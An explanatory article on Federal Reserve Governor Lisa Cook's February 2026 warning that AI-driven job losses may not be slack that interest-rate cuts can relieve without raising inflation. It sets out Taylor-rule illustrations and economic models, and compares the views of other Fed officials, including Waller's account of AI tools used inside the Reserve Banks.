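# Lisa Cook's February 2026 warning on AI and unemployment, and what other Federal Reserve officials said

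## The Federal Reserve and the US economy in February 2026

The Federal Reserve, or Fed, is the central bank of the United States. Its officials set a short-term interest rate that influences borrowing costs across the economy, and they usually cut this rate when unemployment rises. On February 24, 2026, Lisa Cook, one of the Fed's seven governors, told a conference of business economists in Washington that lower rates may be unable to relieve unemployment caused by artificial intelligence without adding to inflation. The warning takes up one paragraph of a short speech, *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel* (2026), and Cook qualified it by saying that it was still too soon to see AI's effects on jobs in national totals.

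Other Fed officials spoke about AI the same day and in the weeks before and after. Their disagreements were often about a few technical terms and how to interpret the same winter data.

### Who sets interest rates

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets a target range, a quarter of a percentage point wide, for the federal funds rate. This is the policy rate, which banks charge one another for overnight loans. Twelve people vote on the range, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to U.S. Economy* (2026): the seven governors, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and four of the other eleven Reserve Bank presidents, who take turns. The Federal Reserve's *About the FOMC* explains that the presidents without a vote still attend the eight regular meetings a year and join the discussion. A non-voter's speech is therefore still a useful guide to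 the debate.

Governors and Reserve Bank presidents are chosen differently. The US President nominates governors and the Senate confirms them, for fourteen-year terms. One term begins every two years (Federal Reserve, 2026), so a President serving four years can normally count on only two openings, plus any created by early departures. The President and Senate also choose one governor to serve as chair for four years.

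Each of the twelve regional Reserve Banks has a president who serves a five-year term. The bank's directors choose the president, subject to the approval of the governors in Washington. Directors with ties to institutions that the Federal Reserve supervises have no part in the choice (Federal Reserve 2016), and neither does the White House.

### The dual mandate and what a rate cut does

In 1977 Congress told the Fed to aim for stable prices and maximum employment, and to keep long-term interest rates moderate. Economists call the goals for prices and employment the dual mandate. Since 2012 the FOMC has defined stable prices as inflation of 2 percent a year, measured by the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), which tracks what consumers pay.

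The Federal Reserve has no numerical target for employment. The Congressional Research Service quotes the Federal Open Market Committee as saying that maximum employment "is not directly measurable and changes over time", largely for reasons unrelated to interest rates. The Federal Reserve's *How We Conduct Monetary Policy* describes maximum employment as the lowest unemployment the economy can sustain with stable inflation. The employment goal therefore depends on inflation, and a rise in unemployment is not automatically a shortfall that the Fed should correct.

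When the FOMC cuts the policy rate, other interest rates fall too, though mostly by less. Loans get cheaper for houses, cars, appliances, machinery and other things people and firms tend to buy on credit. The dollar tends to lose some value, which helps exporters. Spending rises, so firms hire more workers, and the extra demand also pushes up prices and wages. Because a cut affects both jobs and prices through spending, the Fed cannot use it to raise employment without adding to price pressure. The Federal Reserve (2024) cautions that these links are neither direct nor immediate.

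A bank that makes a long-term loan has to guess where the policy rate will be for years. A change in what people expect the Fed to do can therefore move long-term rates before the Fed acts, as the Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy* explains. This is one reason investors study the speeches of individual governors closely.

Most economists think the Fed can permanently change the inflation rate but not the level or growth of output, because long-run output depends on factors such as the size of the labor force and the stock of machines and buildings. If low interest rates push demand past the limit of what the economy can produce, prices eventually rise instead of output. Cook's warning is about where that limit would lie if AI were displacing workers.

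### Slack, unemployment and the two natural rates

Economists use *slack* to mean workers and equipment that are idle because spending is too low. Lower interest rates can put them back to work. For example, a furniture factory that has closed its night shift for lack of orders has slack.

The people from that night shift are in *cyclical unemployment*, which is joblessness caused by weak spending across the economy. If mortgage rates fall and families start moving house again, the orders and jobs will return. *Structural unemployment* is joblessness that remains when spending is adequate, because workers' skills or locations do not match the available jobs. If a bookkeeper loses a job to accounting software in a town where the only employer hiring is a hospital that needs nurses, lower mortgage rates will not qualify the bookkeeper for the open jobs.

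Official statistics do not separate the two. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the government agency that runs the monthly jobs surveys, counts people as unemployed if they have no job, are available for work and are actively looking for it (people on temporary layoff count even if they are not looking). The night-shift worker and the bookkeeper are both counted as unemployed. Officials have to infer from other evidence how much of the unemployment rate is slack.

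Economists usually measure slack against the *natural rate of unemployment*, written u*, which is the rate at which the job market neither pushes inflation up nor pulls it down. If u* is 4 percent and actual unemployment is 6 percent, the economy has two percentage points of slack and room for a rate cut. If u* has risen to 6 percent, there is no slack at the same unemployment rate. Economists can't observe u* directly, so they estimate it, partly from how wages and prices behave, and the estimates can be wrong for a long time before anyone is sure of the error.

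*Labor productivity* is output per hour worked. If an insurance office needed 50 hours of work to settle 100 claims and now needs 40, its labor productivity has risen by a quarter. The office could then settle more claims or employ fewer people, and much of the argument about AI and jobs is about which of these happens.

The *neutral rate*, written r*, is the inflation-adjusted interest rate that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. If the policy rate is 3.6 percent and inflation is 3 percent, the inflation-adjusted rate is about 0.6 percent, which would be mildly stimulating if r* were 1 percent. Like u*, r* is an estimate, and it can change. Several Fed officials thought that faster productivity growth might raise it by encouraging people to invest and spend more. The same policy rate would then stimulate the economy more than before.

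### The January decision

Between the middle of 2024 and the end of 2025, the FOMC cut the policy rate by 1.75 percentage points. The last three cuts, each a quarter point, came one after another in late 2025. Jefferson explained in *Economic Outlook and Supply-Side (Dis)Inflation Dynamics* (2026) that the committee was responding to a greater risk of job losses while the risk of higher inflation had eased somewhat.

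On January 28, 2026, the FOMC stopped cutting rates, voting 10–2 to hold the range at 3.5 to 3.75 percent (Federal Reserve, 2026). Governors Stephen Miran and Christopher Waller dissented in favor of another quarter-point cut. The majority's statement described growth as solid, job gains as low, inflation as "somewhat elevated" and unemployment as showing some signs of stabilizing. Curran reported in *Cook Says Fed May Not Be Able to Counter AI-Driven Job Loss* (2026) that by late February investors expected no further cut until at least the middle of the year.

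| Person | Position in February 2026 | January vote |
|---|---|---|
| Jerome Powell | Governor and chair | Hold |
| Philip Jefferson | Governor and vice chair | Hold |
| Lisa Cook | Governor | Hold |
| Michael Barr | Governor | Hold |
| Christopher Waller | Governor | Cut by a quarter point |
| Stephen Miran | Governor | Cut by a quarter point |
| Neel Kashkari | President, Minneapolis Fed | Hold |
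| Austan Goolsbee | President, Chicago Fed | No vote in 2026 |
| Mary Daly | President, San Francisco Fed | No vote in 2026 |
| Kevin Warsh | Former Fed official, President Trump's choice for next chair | Not on the committee |

Powell's term as chair was due to end in May. On January 30, President Trump said he would nominate Warsh to replace him. In *Trump names Kevin Warsh, former Federal Reserve official, as next Fed chair* (2026), Rugaber expected the choice to bring the Fed closer to the White House. Trump formally nominated Warsh on March 4, after Cook's speech, and Warsh took office on May 22, according to the Federal Reserve's *Kevin Warsh takes oath of office as chairman* (2026). Trump had tried to fire Cook in August 2025 over unproven allegations of mortgage fraud, but a court order kept her in office. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that he cannot fire her while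 she contests the allegations, according to Mueller's *Supreme Court says Trump can’t fire Fed governor* (2026).

### Few hires, few layoffs

The unemployment rate that Cook and Goolsbee cited on February 24 was 4.3 percent. That is the January figure, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), and it stands for 7.4 million people. A year earlier the rate had been 4.0 percent. (February's own rate, which nobody had yet, turned out to be 4.4 percent.)

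The 4.3 percent unemployment rate was low by past standards, and Cook described it as low, but people worried about how little employers were hiring. Employers added an average of only 15,000 jobs a month in 2025. This became clear only on February 11, when the bureau checked its survey against tax records and cut its count of jobs created that year from 584,000 to 181,000. Governor Waller had anticipated this. "This does not remotely look like a healthy labor market," he said in a statement before the revision, according to the public radio station WYSU (2026).

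The same release showed a better January, with 130,000 new jobs. Waller welcomed the figure in a speech on February 23 and noted that the economy had apparently created more jobs that month than in the previous nine combined. But it was weak evidence of a recovery, because health care and social assistance accounted for about 124,000 of the 130,000 jobs, and the bureau treats a monthly change as statistically significant only if it is at least about 122,000.

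Layoffs were rare as well. In December 2025, new hires equaled 3.3 percent of employment, while layoffs and firings equaled 1.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026). Job openings had fallen by almost a million over the year to 6.5 million, or about seven for every eight unemployed people. People with jobs were fairly likely to keep them, but finding one, as a new graduate for example, was harder than one would expect from the unemployment rate.

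Officials drew opposite lessons from this. In remarks to the *42nd Annual NABE Economic Policy Conference* (2026), which Cook also addressed, Goolsbee called the job market steady. Goolsbee argued that the government's crackdown on immigration had slowed labor force growth, so the economy needed far fewer new jobs each month to keep unemployment level, and the weak job counts were a poor measure of slack. If job creation had fallen short, the unemployment rate would have climbed. Recessions also don't normally combine low hiring with low firing. Goolsbee attributed that combination to businesses waiting to see what happens with tariffs and other matters.

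The reasoning holds up reasonably well, though the choice of starting month makes it look stronger. Goolsbee measured from February 2025, when unemployment was 4.2 percent; the rise from January 2025 is three times as large. Jefferson and Powell also attributed slower job growth partly to lower immigration, but both added that employers' demand for workers had softened. Low hiring also carries a risk that a stable unemployment rate does not show. The St. Louis Fed's *The Dual Mandate in Conflict* warns that if a shock sets off layoffs, firms may not be hiring fast enough to absorb the people who lose their jobs, and unemployment could jump.

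Meanwhile, output was growing well. Gross domestic product rose at an annual rate of 4.4 percent in the third quarter of 2025, and Jefferson expected growth of around 2.2 percent in 2026, about the same as in 2025 as a whole. Solid growth with hardly any new jobs is roughly what one would expect if AI were letting firms produce more with the same staff. It also fits a labor force that has almost stopped growing, and the national figures for that winter are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

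### Inflation near 3 percent

Inflation was also a problem. It had been above the 2 percent target for almost five years, and the progress made in 2023 and 2024 had stalled. Four days before Cook spoke, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Income and Outlays, December 2025* (2026) put PCE inflation at 2.9 percent over the year to December, and at 3.0 percent excluding food and energy, whose prices swing the most.

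Jefferson mainly blamed tariffs, which raise the price of imported goods once and then, if all goes well, stop adding to inflation. The Federal Reserve's *Recent Economic and Financial Developments* (2026), a July report to Congress, also linked the rise in 2025 to tariffs on some consumer goods. Goolsbee was less comfortable because prices for services other than housing had risen 3.3 percent in a year, which tariffs are unlikely to have caused.

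With inflation at about 3 percent, the policy rate of 3.5 to 3.75 percent was about 0.5 to 0.75 percent after adjusting for inflation. Jefferson judged the policy rate to be broadly within the range of estimates of neutral. Goolsbee thought the inflation-adjusted rate was close to the consensus estimate of r*, the inflation-adjusted neutral rate, and perhaps slightly below it. He doubted that the Fed was restraining the economy at all. On either view, another cut would have begun to stimulate the economy when inflation was already about a percentage point above the Fed's 2 percent target.

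## Lisa Cook: unemployment that rate cuts may not cure

Cook studied the economics of innovation for two decades before joining the Fed, and she is optimistic about AI in the long run. In the February 24 speech, she said she expected AI to speed up the discovery of ideas, let more people become inventors and create occupations nobody can yet imagine. She pointed out that 60 percent of today's occupations did not exist in 1940. She warned about the period after AI has eliminated some jobs but before the new ones appear.

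### The argument

Cook made her case in a few sentences. Spelled out, it has five steps:

1. AI keeps raising productivity, so economic growth stays strong.
2. Firms cut jobs before AI creates new ones. Unemployment rises in the meantime, and some people stop looking for work.
3. Because the economy is booming, the extra unemployment may not be slack.
4. If it is not slack, lower interest rates add to spending that is already adequate, and inflation rises.
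5. The Fed then has to trade unemployment against inflation. Education, workforce programs and other policies may help the people affected more directly.

Cook did not explain why the unemployed might not count as slack, but she probably had in mind cases like that of the bookkeeper who lost a job to accounting software. If the Fed cuts rates, people in the bookkeeper's town borrow and spend more. Builders and car dealers get more orders and look for carpenters and mechanics, most of whom already have jobs. Employers raise wages to compete for them, which pushes up prices, but the bookkeeper is still out of work.

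Cook said that higher unemployment "may not" reflect slack and that rate cuts "may not" remedy it, and she added that "there is a role for monetary policy". In her scenario the Fed can still cut rates, but inflation would be higher as a result. Some coverage missed this. The headline on Curran's Bloomberg story was about the Fed being unable to counter job losses and didn't mention inflation. Asia Business Daily's *Even If AI Pushes Unemployment Higher, the Fed May Not Cut Rates* went further, describing a trap in which the Fed is unable to cut. Reuters' *Fed's Cook says AI triggering big changes, sees possible short-term unemployment rise* (2026) was closer to the speech, explaining that the Fed could not react "without risking higher inflation".

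In *AI*, a speech to economists in July 2025, Cook (2025) said that AI could change the Fed's estimate of the natural rate of unemployment, and that responding to the disruption of jobs "lies outside the mandate of monetary policy". By February 2026 she sounded less firm and allowed the Fed some role in the response.

### What Cook had seen so far

Cook gave two pieces of evidence that the transition had begun. AI had made large advances in coding, and demand for coders had declined. Unemployment among recent college graduates had risen over the last few years, while some employers were using AI for tasks they used to give to entry-level workers. She gave no figures for either, and low hiring could also explain both. When firms hire as little as they did in 2025, people looking for a first job suffer most, whatever the reason.

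She acknowledged that this showed little while overall unemployment and layoffs were still low. She said "we do not yet know" how the transition will unfold or how intense it will be. Many economists doubt that it will change the unemployment rate much. *Productivity and Employment*, an August 2026 Money and Banking analysis co-written by the economist Stephen Cecchetti, describes a survey in which economists forecast the US economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Their unemployment forecasts hardly differed between the three scenarios.

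The productivity boom is also less certain than Cook's wording implies. Her argument begins "if AI continues to raise productivity", which assumes that it was already doing so. But in the panel discussion after the speech, Curran reported, she said that AI might take five to ten years to show up in economy-wide productivity statistics. If so, the Fed could face rising unemployment years before it could confirm that AI was driving economic growth. Productivity growth picked up after 2023, but Money and Banking found that this began before the boom in AI investment, so that investment cannot have started it.

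Strong growth with few new jobs can also come from building AI, before anyone becomes more productive by using it. The Global Interdependence Center's *Artificial Intelligence, Structural Shifts, and Monetary Policy* (2025) attributes this pattern to spending on AI equipment that raises output, leading AI firms that don't add staff in proportion, and other firms that put off hiring because they are unsure what AI will do. People who are out of work because employers are waiting may well count as slack in the labor market.

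Cook's scenario had not occurred by the summer. The Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), sent to Congress in July, said productivity growth and investment were strong and unemployment had changed little since the start of the year.

### The same reasoning in Miami

Cook had made a similar argument three weeks earlier, with AI in a smaller part. In *Economic Outlook* (2026), a speech to the Economic Club of Miami on February 4, she tried to explain why consumers were so gloomy when the economy was solid. She gave four reasons:

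- Households were comparing the present with the very strong economy of a few years earlier.
- AI had made people uncertain about future jobs.
- The costs of housing, education and care had outgrown wages for decades.
- Prices had risen fast for five years.

Gloom like this usually comes with a downturn, when the Fed would cut rates. Cook called the reasons for it "deeply concerning" but did not think they were a sign of slack "that we can tackle with our typical demand-side monetary policy". For the gloom that came from inflation, the best thing the Fed could do was bring inflation down.

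The Miami speech also explains why Cook was wary of trading more inflation for more jobs. She worried that after so many years of inflation above target, people would come to expect it. She argued that the Fed's promise to return to 2 percent had kept expectations steady and made the fall in inflation from 2022 to 2024 possible. She voted in January to hold rates because she saw the risks as tilted toward inflation. AI might add to inflation for a while, because the costs of AI investment could arrive before the productivity gains that would hold prices down. She said on a Boston Fed panel that policymakers with inflationary trade policies could not rely on AI to offset the effect on prices in time, according to American Banker's *Fed's Cook warns against assuming AI will counter inflation*.

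Some facts in the Miami speech point toward slack, however. Unemployment among young people and Black workers had risen since the previous spring, and Cook noted that both rates tend to move with the business cycle more than overall unemployment does. The share of workers who were part-time for economic reasons had jumped at the end of 2025, and spending by struggling households seemed to have stagnated. Cook still judged the labor market to be roughly in balance, because demand for workers had fallen about as much as supply. But in Miami she treated unemployment among young people as a sign of economic strain, while in Washington she treated unemployment among recent graduates as a sign of AI's effects. The two groups overlap, and the figures alone aren't enough to tell which reading is right.

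### An illustration with the Taylor rule

A simple formula shows how much a rise in u* would weaken the case for a cut. In 1993 the economist John Taylor proposed a rule that relates the policy rate to inflation and the state of the economy. The Fed is not bound by it, but economists still use it as a benchmark, for example in the Philadelphia Fed's *Monetary Policy Benchmarks* (2026). Taylor measured slack by the gap between actual and potential output. As the *Monetary Rules Report* notes, the unemployment gap can take its place. The rule is then:

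policy rate = r* + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) − (u − u*)

The first two terms give a neutral interest rate before adjusting for inflation. The third adds half a point for every point of inflation above the 2 percent target, and the last subtracts one point for every point of unemployment above u*. (Taylor gave the output gap a weight of one half. A point of unemployment corresponds to roughly two points of output, so the weight on unemployment is one.)

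The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from Cook. Let r* be 1 percent, inflation 3 percent, and both unemployment and u* 4.3 percent. That value of u* is reasonable for that winter because Barr (2026), in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, described unemployment as broadly in line with many estimates of its long-run level. The rule gives 1 + 3 + 0.5 − 0 = 4.5 percent. Now suppose that AI helps push unemployment up to 5.3 percent.

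| Case | Unemployment (u) | Natural rate (u*) | Slack | Policy rate under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4.3 | 4.3 | 0 | 4.5 |
| u* unchanged | 5.3 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| u* rises equally | 5.3 | 5.3 | 0 | 4.5 |
| u* rises by half as much | 5.3 | 4.8 | 0.5 | 4.0 |

The last three rows have the same unemployment rate, but the rule implies four quarter-point cuts in the first, none in the second and two in the third. Cook's argument applies fully if u* rises as much as unemployment, which is the case with no cuts. The case with two cuts seems more likely, since AI could leave some people without suitable jobs while others are out of work because spending is weak.

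The changes in the table are more informative than the levels, because the rule's starting point of 4.5 percent was already well above the actual policy rate of 3.5 to 3.75 percent. Someone who took the rule literally would have wanted higher rates even before accounting for AI.

### Displaced workers spend less

When the bookkeeper loses a job, they stop eating out. If enough people do the same, a restaurant lets a waiter go. The waiter has the right skills, lives in the right place, and would have a job again if customers came back. The waiter's unemployment is therefore slack, even though accounting software set off the job losses. Cook did not discuss this second round of job losses in either speech.

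Strong growth doesn't rule out slack. Suppose AI raises what the economy can produce by 4 percent in a year and spending rises by 2.5 percent. Growth looks healthy, but firms have workers and equipment they are not using. Slack depends on whether spending has kept up with the economy's capacity, which grows unusually fast in a productivity boom. Cook's argument has a gap because she moves from strong growth to the possible absence of slack without comparing spending with capacity.

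Rate cuts might even help the bookkeeper a little. If the hospital is busy enough and can't find experienced staff, it has more reason to train someone for a billing or records job. Lower rates would then shorten the search for new work as well as bring back old jobs. It is hard to know how large this effect would be after a wave of AI job losses.

The day before Cook spoke, a post by Citrini Research alarmed investors with a 2028 scenario in which AI displaces so many office workers that consumer spending collapses. *Policy bazooka could fend off jobless AI world*, a Reuters column that week, replied that governments know how to replace missing spending. Western economies had largely shut down in the pandemic and then recovered quickly, helped by fiscal stimulus worth more than 6 percent of GDP. The columnist worried that officials would act too slowly because they feared another inflation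 mistake. The pandemic is an imperfect precedent, though, because many of the people who lost work in 2020 could return to the same kind of job when businesses reopened, while people whose jobs AI has taken could not.

Spending could fall by more than the number of lost jobs would suggest. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, cites estimates that the top fifth of US earners account for 47 to 65 percent of consumer spending, and office workers in this group are among the most exposed to AI. In Chen's model, lower spending squeezes profits, which pushes firms to automate faster and cuts spending again. The cycle stops if new kinds of work appear fast enough, and Chen presents the model as a stress test, not a forecast. Chen expects the first sign to be a hiring freeze, which is hard to spot because the missing jobs were never created.

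### A model of an AI slump

Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, worked out what a central bank can do about this. Workers in their model spend everything they earn. Owners of capital save part of their income, and a larger part as they get richer. Producing anything requires many tasks, and AI raises J, the share of those tasks that machines can do. Wages adjust slowly.

J is also the share of income that goes to capital, which leaves 1 − J for the workers. Since workers spend all of their share, firms can sell everything they produce only if the owners spend or invest the rest:

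J × output = owners' consumption + investment

Fornaro and Wolf show that if the central bank keeps the inflation-adjusted interest rate unchanged, the right-hand side stays the same when J rises. J × output must stay the same too, so output falls. In their numerical example, J rises from 0.40 to 0.43, and output eventually drops by about 7 percent (0.40 ÷ 0.43 = 0.93). At full employment, the same automation would eventually have raised output by 10 percent. Each firm saves money by automating but doesn't take into account that its former workers were other firms' customers.

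The unemployment in this slump is slack, meaning that people are idle because spending is too low. A central bank that supports spending can turn the slump into a boom. At first workers consume less even in the boom, because their share of income falls before productivity has risen much. Later they consume more than they did before AI.

Even so, Fornaro and Wolf end up with Cook's trade-off. Firms that have automated need fewer workers, and will employ everyone only if wages fall relative to prices. Employers rarely cut wages in dollars, so prices have to rise. With full employment and a constant wage, the price level in the model is:

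price level = wage ÷ (output per worker × (1 − J))

When J rises from 0.40 to 0.43, 1 − J falls from 0.60 to 0.57, which on its own raises prices by about 5 percent. Output per worker has to rise by 5 percent to cancel this out. In the first years it doesn't, because firms are still installing the machines, so inflation goes up. Later, productivity gains more than offset this effect, and inflation dips slightly below target. A central bank that refused to accept the early inflation would have to keep policy tight and leave people unemployed.

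This makes slack harder to distinguish from a higher u*. The unemployed in the model are willing to work and have the right skills, but employing all of them pushes inflation up for a while. In that sense, AI has temporarily raised u*.

In the main example, keeping full employment requires a higher inflation-adjusted interest rate at first and a lower one later, which weakens the case for an early rate cut. The rate starts higher because firms invest heavily, expecting the central bank to support future sales. If it is costly for firms to change their investment quickly, the early rise can disappear, and rates then need to fall from the start.

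Cook suggested that policies other than rate cuts may be better suited to the problem, and mentioned education and workforce policy, which would help people whose skills no longer fit the available jobs. Fornaro and Wolf favor employment subsidies or cuts in labor taxes, which lower firms' costs and raise workers' incomes. Prices then rise less and spending holds up better, though at full employment a subsidy can crowd out some investment.

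We can't use the model to estimate how many such people there will be. All of its workers are identical, so the bookkeeper could take any job in town, and structural unemployment in the usual sense cannot occur. The model also leaves out ways AI could create demand for workers. Fornaro and Wolf call their choice of numbers highly speculative and do not claim that a slump is the most likely outcome. Their paper provides good evidence that AI unemployment could be partly slack, but very little evidence of how large that part would be.

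### The precedent of 2003

The Fed has cut rates during a productivity boom before. After the mild recession of 2001, output recovered but jobs did not, partly because companies were getting more out of the computers they had bought in the 1990s. Axios' *How the Fed would respond to AI-pocalypse* (2025) recounts what followed. Unemployment peaked at 6.3 percent in June 2003, in a year when GDP grew 4.3 percent. The Fed cut its rate to 1 percent that month and left it there for a year. At a closed meeting that August, Governor Ned Gramlich argued that a jobless recovery with rising productivity and falling inflation could well call for lower rates.

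The case is evidence against any general claim that the Fed cannot reduce unemployment caused by productivity growth. It is a weaker guide to 2026 because Gramlich's argument depended on falling inflation, whereas inflation was stuck near 3 percent when Cook spoke. Axios also notes that low rates had only a limited effect on job creation in the early 2000s.

Another worry is that cheap credit helps firms pay for automation. In *Understanding the Fed's AI doom loop* (2025), Baab asked whether rate cuts meant to protect jobs could speed up the technology that was replacing them, which he called a "doom loop". Fornaro and Wolf (2021) gave the idea some theoretical support in *Monetary Policy in the Age of Automation*. They found that when firms can choose how much to automate, looser monetary policy may lead them to invest in machines and produce more, with little effect on employment. But they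 also found that running the economy hot might raise productivity and wages in the long run, which would benefit workers who keep or find jobs.

### Telling slack from structural change

The Fed would have to judge in real time how much of the unemployment was slack, and its record on such judgments is poor. Money and Banking compared the first estimates of the output gap with current estimates for the same periods. Across 111 quarters since 1993, the average revision was 1.2 percentage points. With Taylor's weight of one half on the output gap, an error of that size would move the policy rate by 0.6 points, more than two quarter-point rate changes. In 21 of the quarters, the first estimate put output on the wrong side of potential.

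These errors also persist. From 2002 to 2014, a period that includes the 2003 rate cut, the early estimates were always too pessimistic, by 1.5 points on average, so officials saw more slack than economists now think there was. The economist Athanasios Orphanides blamed the same error for much of the high inflation of the 1970s, when policymakers eased to use up slack that did not exist. This history supports Cook's caution, but the opposite error is also possible. If AI raises the economy's capacity faster than the Fed realizes, officials will see too little slack and keep rates too high.

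New York Fed President John Williams made a similar point in May, saying that "real-time identification of structural change is extraordinarily difficult" (Reuters, *Fed's Williams*, 2026). Lenzu (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and monetary policy*, argues that AI makes this harder because it simultaneously changes how the economy responds to ordinary ups and downs and what it can produce. Lenzu suggests watching firms' costs more closely. If wages and other costs are rising more slowly than productivity, there is room for easier policy. If costs keep rising faster than productivity while unemployment rises, Cook's reading looks more plausible.

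Data on how people move between jobs could also help. Money and Banking recommends using these data to separate weak demand for workers from trouble matching them to jobs. If employers have many openings that the unemployed can't fill, the problem is probably structural. If openings are scarce, mismatch is probably not the cause, but a count of vacancies won't show whether they are scarce because customers are spending too little or because AI is doing the work.

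### AI and the neutral rate

Cook also discussed on February 24 how AI might change r*, the neutral interest rate. Companies were spending heavily on data centers and chips in the hope of future productivity gains, even though interest rates were high by the standards of the past 20 years. If investment is that strong, the economy can bear a higher interest rate without slowing, so r* may be higher than before the pandemic. Curran reported that the Fed was already including this effect, and data centers' contribution to growth, in its forecasts.

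The size of the investment makes this plausible. Money and Banking estimates that investment in computers, software and research was adding about one percentage point to yearly growth by early 2026, almost as much as at the peak of the internet boom in 1999.

A higher r* would worsen the trade-off with unemployment. In the Taylor-rule illustration, if unemployment rises to 5.3 percent, half of the increase is slack, and AI investment lifts r* from 1 to 1.5 percent, the rule again gives a policy rate of 4.5 percent. The higher r* offsets the half-point cut that the slack would have justified, even though a cut could help some of the people out of work.

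Cook thought r* could fall again later, once the productivity gains arrive in full and the rush to invest ahead of them ends. She thought inequality could also lower it. If the transition gives well-off consumers a larger share of income, more of that income will be saved, because the rich spend a smaller part of what they receive. Interest rates would then have to be lower to keep total spending up. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, r* also rises during the investment boom and then falls below where it began. In one version, it falls so far that keeping everyone employed would require an interest rate below zero, which the central bank cannot set. Rate cuts would then fail because rates could not go low enough, rather than because of inflation.

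At first sight, the historical data support the link with inequality. In Liberty Street Economics' *The R\*–Labor Share Nexus* (2026), Sophia Cho and John Williams show that workers' share of income and r* have fallen together. From 1970 to 2000, workers received 60 to 65 percent of income in the US nonfarm business sector, and estimates of r* were between 2.5 and 4 percent. In recent years, workers' share has been about 55 percent and r* about 1 percent. The relationship holds up in several statistical tests, and a one-point change in r* is associated with a change of about 2.5 points in workers' share.

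But Cook argues that the distribution of income affects r*, whereas Cho and Williams use r* to explain workers' share of income. They think common causes such as productivity growth and life expectancy drive both, and conclude that faster trend growth could raise r* and workers' share together. If AI permanently speeds up growth, r* might therefore stay high and workers might keep more of the gains than Cook feared. If AI mainly replaces workers with machines, her account of a falling r* is more convincing.

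## Christopher Waller: AI inside the Fed, and AI as a tool

On the same day that Cook spoke about people who might lose their jobs to AI, Waller gave a speech mostly about how Fed employees use it in office work. He was the keynote speaker at an online conference on technology in finance, which the Boston Fed (2026) ran with the Atlanta and Richmond Feds. In his prepared text, *Operationalizing AI at the Federal Reserve* (2026), Waller said that no technology he had seen arrive, including the personal computer and the internet, matched AI's potential to change people's lives. The text contains no forecast for jobs, inflation or interest rates.

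Waller is the governor who oversees the Reserve Banks. They employ about 20,000 people, according to Brookings' *Fed Governor Christopher Waller* (2026), the transcript of a talk he gave in April. Most of these people run payment systems, provide banking services to the Treasury or staff the departments any large organization needs, and have little to do with interest rates.

### One platform for twelve banks

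For most of the Fed's history, each Reserve Bank chose its own technology. Waller thinks this has become wasteful and risky because the banks' systems now depend on one another. The Reserve Banks have therefore built a common AI platform for all their employees. Waller would leave monetary policy and economic research decentralized.

The most common use is as a general assistant for drafting, summarizing and analyzing. Staff use it to pull the main themes out of background papers before meetings (Waller specified that these are not FOMC papers). After a vacation without email, one colleague had the assistant sort her backlog so she could go straight to the messages that needed her expertise.

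Software developers have separate coding tools, which hundreds of them had started using by February. The tools write code, documentation and unit tests, which check that each small piece of a program does what it should. One developer told Waller, "What used to take me two days now takes two hours."

Waller's third use is AI built into software that the legal, risk, procurement and operations departments already have. Employees don't need to learn a new program, and the vendors pay to keep the AI up to date.

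The example closest to monetary policy is the use of AI to read interview notes. Reserve Bank staff talk to businesses and community leaders around the country, and comparing these conversations across regions and years used to take a lot of work. Analysts now use AI to find themes and shifts in mood, then interpret the results themselves. Conversations like these help shape what Reserve Bank presidents say at FOMC meetings. A summary of common themes could leave out an unusual remark, such as one from a trucking company, that would have been the first sign of a downturn. Waller gave no evidence on how often the tools miss such remarks.

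Waller acknowledged that AI systems make things up and can spread errors as fast as they save time. The Fed limits where staff may use them, checks the models, protects its data and holds a person accountable for each decision. Under these rules, Fed economists test models in a closed environment and may not get the newest ones, Waller said at a European Central Bank event, according to American Banker's *Fed's Waller says AI at central bank has strict guardrails*. He joked that he wasn't even allowed to use AI to clean up his email.

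Within those limits, "AI use is not optional." The Reserve Banks are writing basic AI skills and use into employees' performance goals and training them during paid hours. Waller learned this approach as research director at the St. Louis Fed, where a strategic plan went unused until managers put its priorities into people's goals. The approach probably works, but it makes usage figures harder to interpret. If employees have to use AI to meet their goals, their use of it is weak evidence that it helps them.

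### What the time savings can show

A week before Waller's speech, Barr gave more precise figures for a project to update hundreds of databases. AI tools cut the time needed by 50 percent, and testing found and fixed 30 percent more problems than in earlier projects of this kind. He thought many businesses were having similar success.

The government also requires the Board of Governors to publish a list of its AI uses at least once a year, as the Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* explains. The common uses in the Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory 2025* are help with writing, help with coding and summaries of documents. This fits Waller's account, but it can't confirm it, since the list covers the Board in Washington and Waller was describing the Reserve Banks. It also records what the Board uses AI for, without saying how well it works. WatersTechnology's *US Fed reveals its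 five use cases for generative AI* had reported on about a hundred experiments at the Fed, including one of the more promising uses, cleaning up large and messy datasets. (Since October 30, 2026, the Federal Reserve's page on the Board's program has called the technology "super intelligence".)

It is tempting to go from "two days to two hours" to a forecast for the economy. The effect on an organization's productivity depends on how much of its work the tool speeds up:

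hours saved = developers' share of all hours × share of their time spent on the task × time saved on the task

Assuming eight-hour days, the developer's task fell from 16 hours to 2, a saving of 87.5 percent. Although the developer's saving is real, it would reduce an organization's total hours by only about 0.4 percent (0.05 × 0.10 × 0.875) if developers worked 5 percent of those hours and spent a tenth of their time on unit tests. Both of those numbers are made up for illustration.

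The total grows if AI speeds up many other tasks too, so the general assistant may matter more than the coding tools. But Waller gave no measurements for the assistant. We also don't know how long people spend checking the AI's output, or what they do with the time they save.

Barr's figures have the advantage of covering a whole project. However, he compared it with earlier projects that may have been harder, and the staff had presumably learned from them. Officials are also more likely to mention a project in a speech if it went well.

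His belief that other businesses were having similar success also calls for some caution. In a Census Bureau survey he cited, only 17 percent of businesses, and about 30 percent of those with more than 250 employees, were using AI in December 2025. Barr noted that most companies using AI were still experimenting, and that productivity in factories often falls for a while after they adopt new technology, before it improves.

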